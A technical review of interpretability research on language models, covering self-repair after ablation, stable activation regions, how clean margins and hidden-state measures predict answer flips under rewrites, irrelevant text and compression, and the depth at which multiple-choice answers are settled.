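Later layers sometimes compensate for an edit, which researchers call self-repair. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the first known case was in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. Researchers removed three attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that were supplying this name. Two later heads normally lower the name's score in response to those three, and they now lowered it less, which accounted for 39% of the compensation. Other heads that had contributed little before began to raise its score.

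McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) when they replaced the output of a whole attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original top answer, and feed-forward layers that had been lowering that answer's score lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure this compensation, called self-repair, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They remove a head and compare the change in a token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head adds to the logit without going through later layers. If a head adds 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. In Pythia-1B, they found partial repair of many heads on average over a million tokens of ordinary text. The amount varied greatly from token to token,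 and removing a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the last hidden state, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits grow. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

Normalisation may protect the margin between two options much less than it protects a single logit. Suppose a token's logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes normalisation scale all the logits up by 2%. The logit becomes 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the head also contributed 0.5 to a margin of 1.0, the margin becomes 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. Normalisation has restored 0.19 of the logit but only 0.01 of the margin. It also can't restore the original answer once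 the margin has changed sign. Figures for single logits may therefore overstate how much self-repair preserves a model's choice between two options.

Later heads or neurons can offset much of a change's effect on the margin. Suppose a head adds 1.0 nat to the margin and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the margin falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often accounted for much of this compensation, though the neurons involved varied by prompt.

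The margin can recover even if the hidden state doesn't return to its original value. If an edit lowers the margin by 0.8 and later layers raise it by 0.7, the answer may stay the same even though those layers have moved the state further from its original value in other directions. A small effect on the answer therefore doesn't prove that the edited part was unimportant.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) reported in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other in five of seven major open-weight model families. This happened on nearly all tokens, even without an edit to the hidden states. They suggest this counteraction helps explain why weak steering often fails.

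### Stable regions

An edit can also have little effect because the model's output is nearly constant around the original state. Researchers call such an area a stable region or activation plateau. As an illustration, let $s$ be the fraction of the way from one state to another, and suppose the margin is $m(s) = 3\tanh(10(0.5-s))$:

| Fraction of the way | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
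| Margin (nats) | 3.00 | 2.89 | 2.28 | −2.28 | −3.00 |

Covering the first 30% of the distance lowers the margin by 0.11 nats. Moving from 40% to 60% is a smaller change in the same direction, but it lowers the margin by about 4.6 nats and flips the answer. The gradient at the start is not useful for predicting this. If the margin kept falling at that initial rate, it would reach zero only after about 550 times the whole distance, but it actually reaches zero halfway.

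Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found this pattern by mixing the states of two prompts after the first layer and running the remaining layers on the mixture. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in". As they increased the second state's share, the final state barely changed at first, then changed sharply and levelled off. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve.

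The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models gave almost straight lines. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. However, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models.

The width of a plateau depends on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated early-layer states without changing their length and found that some directions affected the output probabilities up to about 70 times as much as others. They also built directions for individual concepts, for example from the difference between "He ran home" and "She ran home". The model was more sensitive to these directions than to mixtures of two of them.

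To measure this, they recorded how large a change had to be before the output moved by a set amount, then fitted the curve

$$x^p + y^p = 1,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of the two directions in the mixture, each divided by the amount needed on its own. If $p = 2$, a mixture needs the same overall size as a single direction. The median for concept directions was 2.3, compared with about 2 for random ones. At 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger. The difference was consistent across the six models, but it is too small to explain why some large changes leave an answer intact. They interpret it as a sign that models correct errors, though they acknowledge that plateaus could reflect a more general learned robustness.

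Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined the points between two hidden states from real text. Later layers packed the points around each state closer together and spread out those in between, forming a barrier. Pairs of artificial states with matching statistics generally had no such barrier. Artificial states also behaved increasingly like natural ones as they passed through the layers, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction.

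In Llama 3.1 8B, moving hidden states from English text in a direction associated with Chinese changed the output to Chinese as the states entered the neighbouring region. On text from a new source, the output was Chinese 77.9% of the time when the size of the change was chosen separately for each token so that the state landed in that region, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed size. Choosing the size that best avoided non-Chinese output for each token, which was treated as an upper limit, produced Chinese 82.4% of the time. These results support the idea that the regions matter, although the gain over the best fixed size is only about 3 percentage points.

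An artificial edit may start from or end at a state that lacks this protection. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that its synthetic states did not have plateaus like those around real ones. So how easily the output changes at such a state is a poor guide to how the model handles a natural rewrite.

It is less clear how much stable regions explain in forced-choice tasks. The clearest jumps are between states for different words or languages, whereas two versions of an exam question usually end with the same token and have similar contexts. For similar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves, which they attribute to both prompts lying in the same region. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complex pattern when the same token appears in slightly different contexts. A direct test would be to mix the last-token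 states of an original question and its rewrite in small steps, and plot the margin between the same two options at each step. A flat stretch followed by a sharp drop would be evidence of a stable region, while a steady decline would suggest that the answer stayed the same because the change was too small or in the wrong direction to flip it.

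## How to predict which changes will flip the answer

Whether a hidden-state change flips the answer depends on the direction of the change, which is unknown until someone runs the changed prompt. Measuring the clean margin takes only one run of the original prompt, and it predicts flips well, so any predictor built from hidden states has to be compared with it.

### The clean margin alone

Suppose a certain kind of change adds a random amount to every margin, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If these amounts follow a normal distribution, an item with clean margin $m$ flips with probability

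$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ nats, the flip rate is 50% at a tie, 34% at a margin of 0.2, 16% at 0.5 and 2% at 1.0.

*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested this formula on LLaDA and Dream, two language models that fill in many positions of a text at once. After compression to 4 bits, tokens with an original margin below 0.1 changed 47% of the time in LLaDA and 51% in Dream. The margin separated changed tokens from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.987 in LLaDA and 0.939 in Dream. With $\sigma$ fitted to the same data, the predicted flip rates differed from the observed ones by an average of 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively.

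These AUROCs are probably so high because most tokens in ordinary text have very large margins, which makes them easy to classify as safe. Exam questions are harder to separate. For the rewritten MMLU questions, the clean margin's AUROC was 0.869 in Qwen3-32B, and Hu and colleagues found only 0.787 in Gemma 4 31B.

### What hidden states add

Hu and colleagues then tested whether hidden states improve on those figures. They kept the questions that each model answered correctly in the original wording, and counted a failure whenever one of the six rewrites led to a wrong answer. Their score combines the clean margin $M$ with two measurements at the last prompt token. The displacement $D$ is the distance between the original's state and the rewrite's state at the start of a short stretch of layers, and $G$ is the local gain across that stretch. A logistic regression turns the three into a probability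 of failure $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_M M + \beta_D D + \beta_G G,$$

with each measurement rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the fitted score, a larger margin lowers the risk, while a larger displacement or gain raises it.

| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 399 of 500 | 428 of 500 |
| Rewrites of those questions | 2,394 | 2,568 |
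| Failures | 193 (8.1%) | 185 (7.2%) |
| Layers used | 52 to 54 of 64 | 38 to 45 of 60 |
| AUROC, clean margin alone | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| AUROC, all three measurements | 0.953 | 0.910 |

The way Hu and colleagues held out data makes this result more convincing. The six rewrites of a question share the same clean margin and much of the same text, so a score trained on five of them would have an unfair advantage on the sixth. A score trained on one type of rewrite might also learn patterns specific to that type. They therefore tested the score on each type after training it without that type, and also removed from the training data every rewrite of the questions being tested. For Qwen, the AUROC for the six types ranged from 0.945 to 0.959. In a separate test that held out only questions, adding the type of rewrite as an input to the score didn't improve the AUROC (0.951 with the type, 0.952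 without).

A predictor could do well just by detecting which questions are hard. To rule this out, Hu and colleagues compared rewrites of the same question. In Qwen, 92 questions had both failed and successful rewrites, which gave 625 pairs of one failed and one successful rewrite. The clean margin is the same for both rewrites in a pair, so it can't distinguish them. The failed rewrite had the larger displacement in 68.0% of pairs and the larger gain in 77.8%. It had the larger sum of the two measurements, after rescaling, in 81.4% of pairs, compared with 62.1% for a prediction based only on the type of rewrite.

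A regression that compared only cases within the same question gave a similar result. A one-standard-deviation increase in log displacement multiplied the odds of failure by 2.54, and the same increase for gain multiplied them by 5.46. Hidden-state changes therefore contain information about failures that question difficulty doesn't explain.

### Limits of the hidden-state score

The score provides evidence about how failures develop inside the model, but it is of little use as an early warning. Computing it requires the rewrite's hidden state after layer 54 of 64, and running the last ten layers would give the answer itself. Measurements that ended at layer 48 gave an AUROC of 0.877, barely above the clean margin's 0.869. Halfway through the model, the gradient-based estimate reached only 0.683.

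Hu and colleagues also chose the stretch of layers on the same data that produced the results. The AUROC was 0.906 at layer 50, 0.923 at layer 52, 0.953 at layer 54 and 0.916 at layer 56, and they report the highest. Testing on held-out questions guards against overfitting the regression's coefficients, but not against overfitting the choice of layers. That choice mattered in a test across models, where a score trained on Qwen reached 0.900 on Gemma when each model used its own best layers, but 0.811 when both used the relative depth that was best for Qwen.

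Some of the failures may be reasonable answers to a changed question rather than mistakes. In an AI-assisted review of 600 rewrites, the reviewer rejected every example from three of the six types because the rewrite might have changed the task. The score worked about equally well on accepted and rejected rewrites (0.953 and 0.961), so it may predict that an answer will change without distinguishing mistakes from reasonable answers. Hu and colleagues treat the review's labels as preliminary.

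The most serious test was on ReClor, a set of logical reading questions. Hu and colleagues took the score fitted on MMLU and applied it without refitting:

| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 15 of 604 | 14 of 680 |
| AUROC, clean margin alone | 0.956 | not reported |
| AUROC, original score | 0.926 | 0.934 |
| AUROC, score using both displacements | 0.978 | 0.969 |

The original score did worse than the clean margin in Qwen. The version in the last row, which replaces the gain with the displacement at the end of the stretch, did better, but Hu and colleagues developed it after seeing the original score's result in Qwen. They settled on it before testing Gemma, but the clean margin's figure for Gemma is missing, so we can't tell whether hidden states helped there at all. There were only 15 failures, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUROC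 by 0.067, which is more than the differences between these predictors.

The original score also overestimated the risk. It gave Qwen's rewrites an average 10.0% chance of failing, but only 2.5% failed. AUROC doesn't measure this error, since dividing every predicted probability by four would leave the ranking unchanged.

The direction of a change may be more helpful than its size. In a later ReClor run with 14 failures, Hu and colleagues refitted the scores and obtained an AUROC of 0.954 for the clean margin and 0.974 for the original three measurements. They then added an estimate of how far the change at layer 54 would lower the margin, based on the margin's gradient there, and the AUROC rose to 1.000. A perfect score on 14 failures is weak evidence about future data. The estimate also requires the correct answer and both runs, so it can help explain a failure but can't be used to predict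 one.

A more practical use of the score is finding fragile prompts. Hu and colleagues used it to select rewrites of 241 new MMLU questions without looking at the model's answers. In the final high-risk selection, 20.0% of the rewrites failed, compared with 2.5% of those chosen for low risk. This eightfold difference overstates the benefit over random selection, since about 8% of rewrites failed in the original data.

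### A straight line for irrelevant text

Some changes push most margins the same way, which makes flips easier to predict than under random noise. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. They measured the margin of "yes" over "no" and found that the new margin was close to a straight-line function of the old one:

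$$m_{\text{new}} \approx a\,m_{\text{old}} + b.$$

In an invented example with $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.5$, a "yes" answer flips when $0.8m - 0.5$ is negative, which happens when the clean margin $m$ is between 0 and 0.625. An item at 0.5 moves to −0.1 and flips, while one at 0.7 moves to 0.06 and stays "yes". "No" answers don't flip, because their margins stay negative. The slope $a$ shrinks margins but can't change their sign because it is positive, so the flips come from the offset $b$. In general, with a positive slope and a negative offset, the items that flip have clean margins between 0 and $-b/a$.

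The last column of this table gives that upper limit for the fitted values:

| Model | Questions | $a$ | $b$ | $R^2$ | "Yes" flips below (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE | 0.55 | −1.05 | 0.90 | 1.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER | 0.52 | −1.15 | 0.79 | 2.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MME | 0.54 | −1.08 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA | 0.48 | −0.92 | 0.74 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | POPE | 0.56 | −1.58 | 0.86 | 2.82 |
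| Qwen2-VL-2B | AMBER | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.86 | 2.73 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | MME | 0.56 | −1.13 | 0.74 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | GQA | 0.62 | −1.55 | 0.78 | 2.50 |

On POPE, the line for LLaVA predicts that an irrelevant passage turns "yes" into "no" even when the model originally favoured "yes" by odds of 6 to 1. Even so, few answers will change if few items have margins in that range. LLaVA changed 2.3% of its answers on POPE and 9.0% on MME.

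Wang and colleagues offer a simple account of why the relation might be linear. Attention divides a fixed total weight among the tokens, so an added passage takes weight from the image and the question. If the original input keeps a share $\lambda$ and the rest of the model responds roughly linearly, then

$$m_{\text{new}} \approx \lambda\,m_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)\,m_{\text{passage}},$$

where $m_{\text{passage}}$ is the margin that the passage would produce by itself. For LLaVA on POPE, the fitted values would imply $m_{\text{passage}} = -1.05/0.45 = -2.3$, a clear lean towards "no". They present this account as a motivation and don't claim that it establishes the cause.

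The line is an average, and individual items scatter around it. If the scatter in the invented example has a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, an item with a clean margin of 0.5 flips 60% of the time and one with 0.7 flips 44% of the time, so some items below the 0.625 limit don't flip and some above it do. Some results also don't fit the line. LLaVA said "yes" 2.3 percentage points more often on GQA when the passage was present, although its fitted line only allows flips from "yes" to "no".

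To test how much the line explains, Wang and colleagues fitted it on some of LLaVA's items and inverted it to correct the margins of others. For this test, they introduced the passage as a caption that might be related to the image, which strengthened its effect. The correction reduced the flip rate from 16.6% to 6.1% on POPE and from 36.3% to 14.8% on GQA. Across the four question sets, it removed 53% to 63% of the flips. A line fitted only on POPE worked nearly as well on the other three sets, so the pattern partly generalizes across question sets for this model and this type of passage. The remaining flips depend on something other than the clean margin.

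### Near-ties inside generated text

When a model writes out its reasoning, a near-tie between two wordings long before the answer can change that answer. In one example from *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B saw two nearly identical pictures of a robot. Its replies matched until one continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task", and they ended in different answers. Slight changes in image exposure also flipped commercial models' answers on a set of science questions, at rates of 9.6% for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

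Jung and colleagues examined replies from Qwen and Gemma models whose answers had flipped. They compared the tokens where the two versions' predictions differed with those where they agreed. The gap between the two highest probabilities was below 0.3 for 93.0% of the 2,775 differing tokens and 11.7% of the 88,071 others. These figures imply that about 2,600 differing tokens and 10,300 matching ones had a small gap. Only about one in five tokens with a small gap therefore differed, so a small gap is a poor predictor of divergence. Because the gap is a difference in probability, it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of nats.

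Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, edited hidden states at low-margin tokens, where the model's top two choices were nearly tied, and at high-margin tokens. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct discussed a health policy for 20 rounds, always choosing the most probable token, which made the discussion exactly repeatable. The researchers changed the hidden state after layer 27 at selected tokens and checked whether the text diverged within the next ten tokens. The text diverged in 604 of 5,120 runs at low-margin tokens (11.8%) and in none of 2,560 runs at high-margin tokens.

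The thousands of runs come from only ten low-margin and five high-margin tokens, each tested with many edits, so they are far from independent. Some edits were as large as the hidden state. Without the two largest edit sizes, 142 of 3,840 runs (3.7%) at low-margin tokens diverged, and still none did at high-margin tokens. The contrast appeared again in further tests with other tokens, other policy questions and a smaller model.

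The direction of the edit also mattered. Moving the state in the direction that lowers the margin fastest changed the text in 43.3% of runs, compared with 2.5% for edits of the same sizes at the same tokens in the opposite direction.

A different token often does not change the decision. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued 15 of the changed discussions to the end. All 15 still differed in wording, but only three ended in a different decision. So when a model reasons before answering, low-margin tokens mark places where the text may change, but finding out whether the answer changes too requires further runs from those places.

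### Flips after compression

Compressing a model changes its weights but not the prompt, so it tests whether the clean margin also predicts flips caused by weight changes. Dutta and colleagues found that answers with small margins change most often. Later studies measured how well this rule holds.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compressed a small model that scores a fixed list of options in one pass. Rerunning the original model with different batches changed none of its 2,294 decisions, so the flips below are not run-to-run noise. The study used half of 1,494 synthetic items to fit a straight line that predicts the compressed model's margins from the original's, then used that line to predict the flip rate on the other half.

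| Compression | Slope | Offset | $R^2$ | Flips observed | Flips predicted | AUROC of clean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.99 |
| 4-bit weights | 1.01 | −0.43 | 0.72 | 5.4% | 4.2% | 0.91 |
| 3-bit weights | 0.95 | −1.23 | 0.39 | 15.3% | 13.7% | 0.78 |
| Top 4 layers deleted | 1.00 | −1.31 | 0.83 | 0.4% | 7.6% | 0.98 |
| Top 8 layers deleted | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 2.4% | 11.6% | 0.91 |

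The line predicts the number of flips fairly well when weights are rounded, but badly when layers are deleted, even with an $R^2$ of 0.83. A high $R^2$ is not evidence that a line predicts flips, because most items have margins far from zero and largely determine the fit, whereas flips depend on what happens close to zero.

The clean margin ranked the flipped items well even where the line failed. It did worse under harsher compression, as the noise formula would suggest. When $\sigma$ is large compared with the margins, many confident answers flip too, so knowing the margin helps less.

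The same compression can change a much larger share of a model's answers on one set of questions than on another. On synthetic items like those used in training, 4% of the model's margins were below 1 nat, and compressing the weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its answers. On public exam questions, 59% of its margins were below 1 nat, and the same compression changed 21.4%.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for this dependence. When changes to the margin are small, symmetric and unrelated to the margin's size,

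$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,\overline{|\Delta m|},$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the share of items per nat of margin close to zero, and $\overline{|\Delta m|}$ is the average size of the shift for items near a tie. The factor of one half is there because only shifts towards zero can cause a flip. If 10% of items per nat lie near zero and the average shift is 0.3 nats, the formula predicts that 1.5% of answers flip. Felicio found that compression lowered the margins of near-ties about as often as it raised them (the median share of downward shifts was 50.4%), unlike the irrelevant passages above.

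Felicio also compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. The share of tokens that changed was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, with a median ratio of 1.05. Total variation therefore gives a quick estimate of how many decisions changed, but not which ones. The estimate can fail when layers are deleted. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, the median ratio for deleted layers was 0.07 on the familiar items, because deletion changed the probabilities greatly without changing which option was most probable.

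Reward models, which score other models' answers, show a similar pattern. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) compressed reward models and defined the margin as the difference between two answers' scores. The margin distinguished choices that flipped from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.927. A more detailed formula with a slope and an offset predicted held-out flips better than the simple noise formula in only 17 of 30 cases, about what chance would give.

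Predicting how many choices will flip is a separate task. Counting the flips on 200 sample problems predicted the rate on similar problems with an average error of 0.99 percentage points, while the noise formula was off by 2.35. When the new problems came from a different set, the noise formula was more accurate. Its error was 0.59 or 1.10 points, depending on the direction, compared with 3.40 for the sample count. A regression on the margin transferred about as well as the noise formula, so the benefit probably comes from using the new problems' margins rather than from the normal distribution.

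None of these predictors shows whether the flips will make the model better or worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) measured how far compression moved a model's probabilities. This measure consistently predicted how many answers changed, but it predicted whether they improved only on some tasks and at some levels of compression.

### A procedure

The following steps test whether a hidden-state measurement helps to predict flips in a new experiment.

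1. Write down what counts as a flip before collecting data, including whether a change between two wrong answers counts.
2. For each item, log the question, the type of change, the option chosen on the original prompt, the clean margin and the margin after the change. Log the last-token hidden states at a few layers fixed in advance, together with the noise floor from repeat runs.
3. Compute the AUROC of the clean margin alone. This is the baseline to beat. For comparisons between rewrites of one question, where the clean margin is constant, use the type of rewrite and the number of words changed as the baseline.
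4. Keep all versions of a question on the same side of the split between training and test data. To claim that the predictor works for new types of change, leave out whole types as well. Choose the layers using only the training data, and repeat that choice in every split.
5. Add displacement and local gain to the clean margin, and report the difference in AUROC with an interval obtained by resampling questions. Resampling individual rewrites would make the interval too narrow. In Hu and colleagues' data, for example, Qwen's 193 failures came from only 93 questions.
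6. Compare the average predicted risk with the observed flip rate, and report the number of flips. Then freeze the predictor and test it on a different dataset. If flips there are as rare as on ReClor, 400 rewrites will contain about ten, which is enough to notice a fourfold overestimate but too few to choose between two good predictors.

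## Where in the network the answer is settled

In Qwen3-32B, the hidden-state measurements that best predicted flips came from a window about four fifths of the way through the network. Other researchers have looked for the depth at which an answer forms, either by reading a margin at every layer or by editing one layer after another. Most find that the last token's state begins to control the answer between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network. The model may already have chosen an option by then, at an earlier position in the prompt.

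### Reading a margin at every layer

The logit lens applies the model's output step to an intermediate state. For the state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, the margin is

$$m_\ell = N(h_\ell) \cdot (u_A - u_B),$$

where $N$ is the final normalisation. At the last layer this is the real decision margin. At an earlier layer it is the margin the model would produce if it skipped all the remaining layers.

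The output step is suited to states in the form that the last layer produces, and earlier states may not have that form yet. Suppose the readout direction is (1, 0), but a middle layer records the coming answer in the second coordinate. The state is (3, 1) on questions that the model will answer with A and (3, −1) on those it will answer with B. Ignoring normalisation, the lens gives a margin of 3 in both cases, so the model appears to favour A on every question. The state already distinguishes the two answers, but the difference doesn't affect the margin until a later layer moves it into the first coordinate.

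For this reason, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, use the tuned lens, which first passes the state through a fitted map:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring each layer's predicted probabilities close to the final ones. In the example, a map that swaps the two coordinates gives margins of +1 and −1. But because the map learns to predict the final output, it may use clues that the model hasn't yet turned into a preference.

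Even the tuned lens shows little about the answer in early layers. In Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in English text, compared with about a third of final predictions. About 80% of the first-layer predictions had changed by the last layer. In an early layer, the margin between "A" and "B" may compare two tokens that rank far below "the".

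*Wrong Before Right* (2026) uses 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the right answer, such as a negation. At each layer, it subtracts one prompt's margin from the other's to cancel any shared bias towards one answer token. The layer of commitment is the last one at which this difference has the opposite sign from the final output. The paper reports that the difference often has the wrong sign in the middle of the network, and that late layers correct it. Subtraction would not remove every artefact of the lens, though. If a middle layer stored the right answer with its sign reversed along the readout direction, the lens would show a preference for the wrong answer that the model never had.

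### Trajectories that cross zero

*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026), a single-author preprint, tracks the margin between the correct answer letter and the strongest wrong one at every layer. It covers 3,000 MMLU questions in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 9,000 trajectories. In the trajectory that Rana presents as representative, the margin crosses zero and then crosses back before the final layer.

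Rana calls a trajectory stable if the margin has settled in the "tail" of the network, and unstable if it still moves too much there. Combining this with the final answer gives four groups:

| Model | Correct, stable | Correct, unstable | Wrong, stable | Wrong, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 392 | 1,618 | 476 | 514 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 986 | 862 | 417 | 735 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 333 | 1,310 | 204 | 1,153 |
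| All | 1,711 (19.0%) | 3,790 (42.1%) | 1,097 (12.2%) | 2,402 (26.7%) |

Correct but unstable trajectories are the largest group overall, although not in Llama. Across the three models, 69% of correct answers and 69% of wrong ones were unstable, so stability had almost no overall relation to correctness. But correct answers were unstable more often than wrong ones in Qwen (80% against 52%) and less often in Llama (47% against 64%).

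These group sizes depend on how long the tail is and how much movement the rule allows, and the preprint gives neither value. Rana describes the groups as conventions rather than natural kinds. Some of the late movement may also come from the readout, since a lens margin can change when the answer becomes readable, even if the preference stays the same. An unstable trajectory can still end with a large margin, which would make the answer hard to flip. The preprint doesn't test whether unstable answers flip more often than stable ones with the same final margin.

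Rana traced 600 prompts per model, 150 from each group, and measured how far attention and the feed-forward part each moved the margin towards the correct option at each layer. A linear combination of the two measurements predicted the margin's next step on held-out prompts with an $R^2$ of 0.90 in Qwen, 0.76 in Llama and 0.91 in Mistral. Attention averaged +0.14 in stable correct trajectories and −0.16 in stable wrong ones, while the feed-forward part averaged −0.22 and −0.18 respectively.

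Rana concludes that attention is the clearest source of movement towards the right answer in stable correct trajectories. But the two averages for those trajectories add up to −0.08, a net movement towards the wrong answer, so they can't fully explain how the correct option came to lead.

In a simulation, Rana replaced the numbers for late layers in a failing trajectory with those from a stable correct one, then added up the margin again. Replacing the attention numbers raised the final margin by 1.18 on average, while replacing the feed-forward numbers raised it by 4.74. Under another rule for pairing trajectories, the effects were −0.31 and +5.75, respectively. Rana did not run the model with the replaced parts, so these results leave out any response from other layers, such as self-repair.

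Rana also deleted marked pieces of the question and ran the models again. Deleting text labelled as evidence lowered the margin by 2.92 nats on average, and deleting text labelled as a distractor raised it by 2.18. Shuffling the labels reduced the separation between the two groups from 5.09 to 0.48. However, this control can't rule out circular labels, because if the labels were based on how deletion moved the margin, the groups would differ by construction and shuffling would still remove the difference.

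### First the content, then the letter

Wong and colleagues propose that a model answering a multiple-choice question picks an option and finds its letter in separate stages. Using school science questions with four options, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from hidden states, to identify the winning option from the state at one token. At the line break after the last option, the probes could identify the winner in the middle layers of both Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the text "Answer: (" that follows, they could identify it clearly only in later layers.

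When options are labelled A to D in order, a probe that reads the winning option's place in the list gives the same results as one that reads its letter. Wong and colleagues separated the two by randomly reassigning the letters, leaving the option texts in place, and testing the same probes without retraining. At the line break, in the middle layers, the probe still identified the place of the winning text but not its new letter. Close to the answer, the pattern reversed. This is good evidence that information about place and letter appears at different points, although the early signal may represent the option's place in the list rather than its meaning.

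To test for cause, the researchers took only the part of the state that the probe reads and copied it from one run into another in which the letters or the texts were swapped. Copying at the line break or at the word "Answer" restored almost none of the original answer's logit, while copying at the final "(" restored all of it or more in late layers. The causal evidence is therefore much stronger for the letter stage than for the content stage. The probe can read the early signal, but the model may rely on some other part of the state to carry its choice forward.

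Another of their interventions indicates that part of what affects the answer is already tied to the letters while the model is reading the list, not only at the end. They copied a single direction at the line break after each option. A different probe had linked this direction to whether an option is correct. In the runs where letters had changed places, copying it to the option with the same letter restored 0.87 of the logit in Llama and 0.45 in Qwen, while copying it to the option with the same text restored −0.01 and 0.05.

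Unusual option letters provide separate evidence for late binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) labelled the options Q, Z, R and X instead of A to D. In Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the logit lens at first gave high scores to the unused letters A, B, C and D, and the scores moved to the actual letters only in later layers. This is consistent with the models first identifying the option's place in the list, then replacing the usual letter for that place with the one in the prompt.

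If choosing and lettering are separate, a hidden-state change can alter one without the other. Suppose a model favours "heat" over "light" by 1.0 nat whichever letters they have, and two edits have these effects:

| Margin of "heat" over "light" | "Heat" is A, "light" is B | "Heat" is B, "light" is A |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Edit that weakens the preference for "heat" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
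| Edit that weakens the letter A | −0.5 | +2.5 |

With the first assignment of letters to options, both edits flip the answer by the same amount. As with the option-order checks, reversing the letters shows which edit changed the model's preference for an option's content.

If a model answers "A" whatever the options say, a change at the end of the list could also alter which text is chosen without altering the letter. A researcher who recorded only letters would then conclude that the change had no effect.

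### When the last token takes control

Edits to different tokens work at different depths. On their calendar questions, Haim and McNamee also pushed the hidden state of the starting month's token towards another month. This changed the model's preference mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, whereas edits to the last token worked mainly in the last third. Edits to the number of months behaved like edits to the starting month. This is probably because attention copies information from these tokens to the last one, and editing their hidden states after that has little effect.

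The same transition appeared in ordinary text. Haim and McNamee compared the states of different tokens from Wikipedia passages and measured how much the models' predictions at those tokens differed. The angle between two states was unrelated to this difference in early layers, but began to track it at about the depth where last-token edits started to work. Euclidean distance had no stable relation to it at any depth. This supports using cosine distance to measure displacement in late layers.

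Wiegreffe and colleagues used patching to find where the transition happens in multiple-choice questions. They ran the same question with the correct answer under different letters, then copied the last token's state from one run into the other. On a simple colour-copying task in Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state before layer 24 left the predicted letter unchanged. Layer 24 played the key role in switching the letter, and later layers didn't undo the switch. Layer 24 was also key on HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions, although layers 22 and 23 had small effects there.

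With the logit lens, the predicted letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29, two to five layers after the point where patching showed that the state already determined the letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a model needs a couple of layers to turn that information into higher scores for the right token. A jump in a lens margin may therefore come after the choice has reached the last token.

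Gupta and colleagues found an earlier transition, where the model fixes the set of possible answers. This can happen well before it settles on one of them. With the tuned lens, the letters A to D filled the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers, but the leading letter kept changing after that, with some lean towards A in the middle layers. To check this without a lens, they copied states from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into exam questions. The model still answered with a letter when they copied states early in the network, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied them after the transition.

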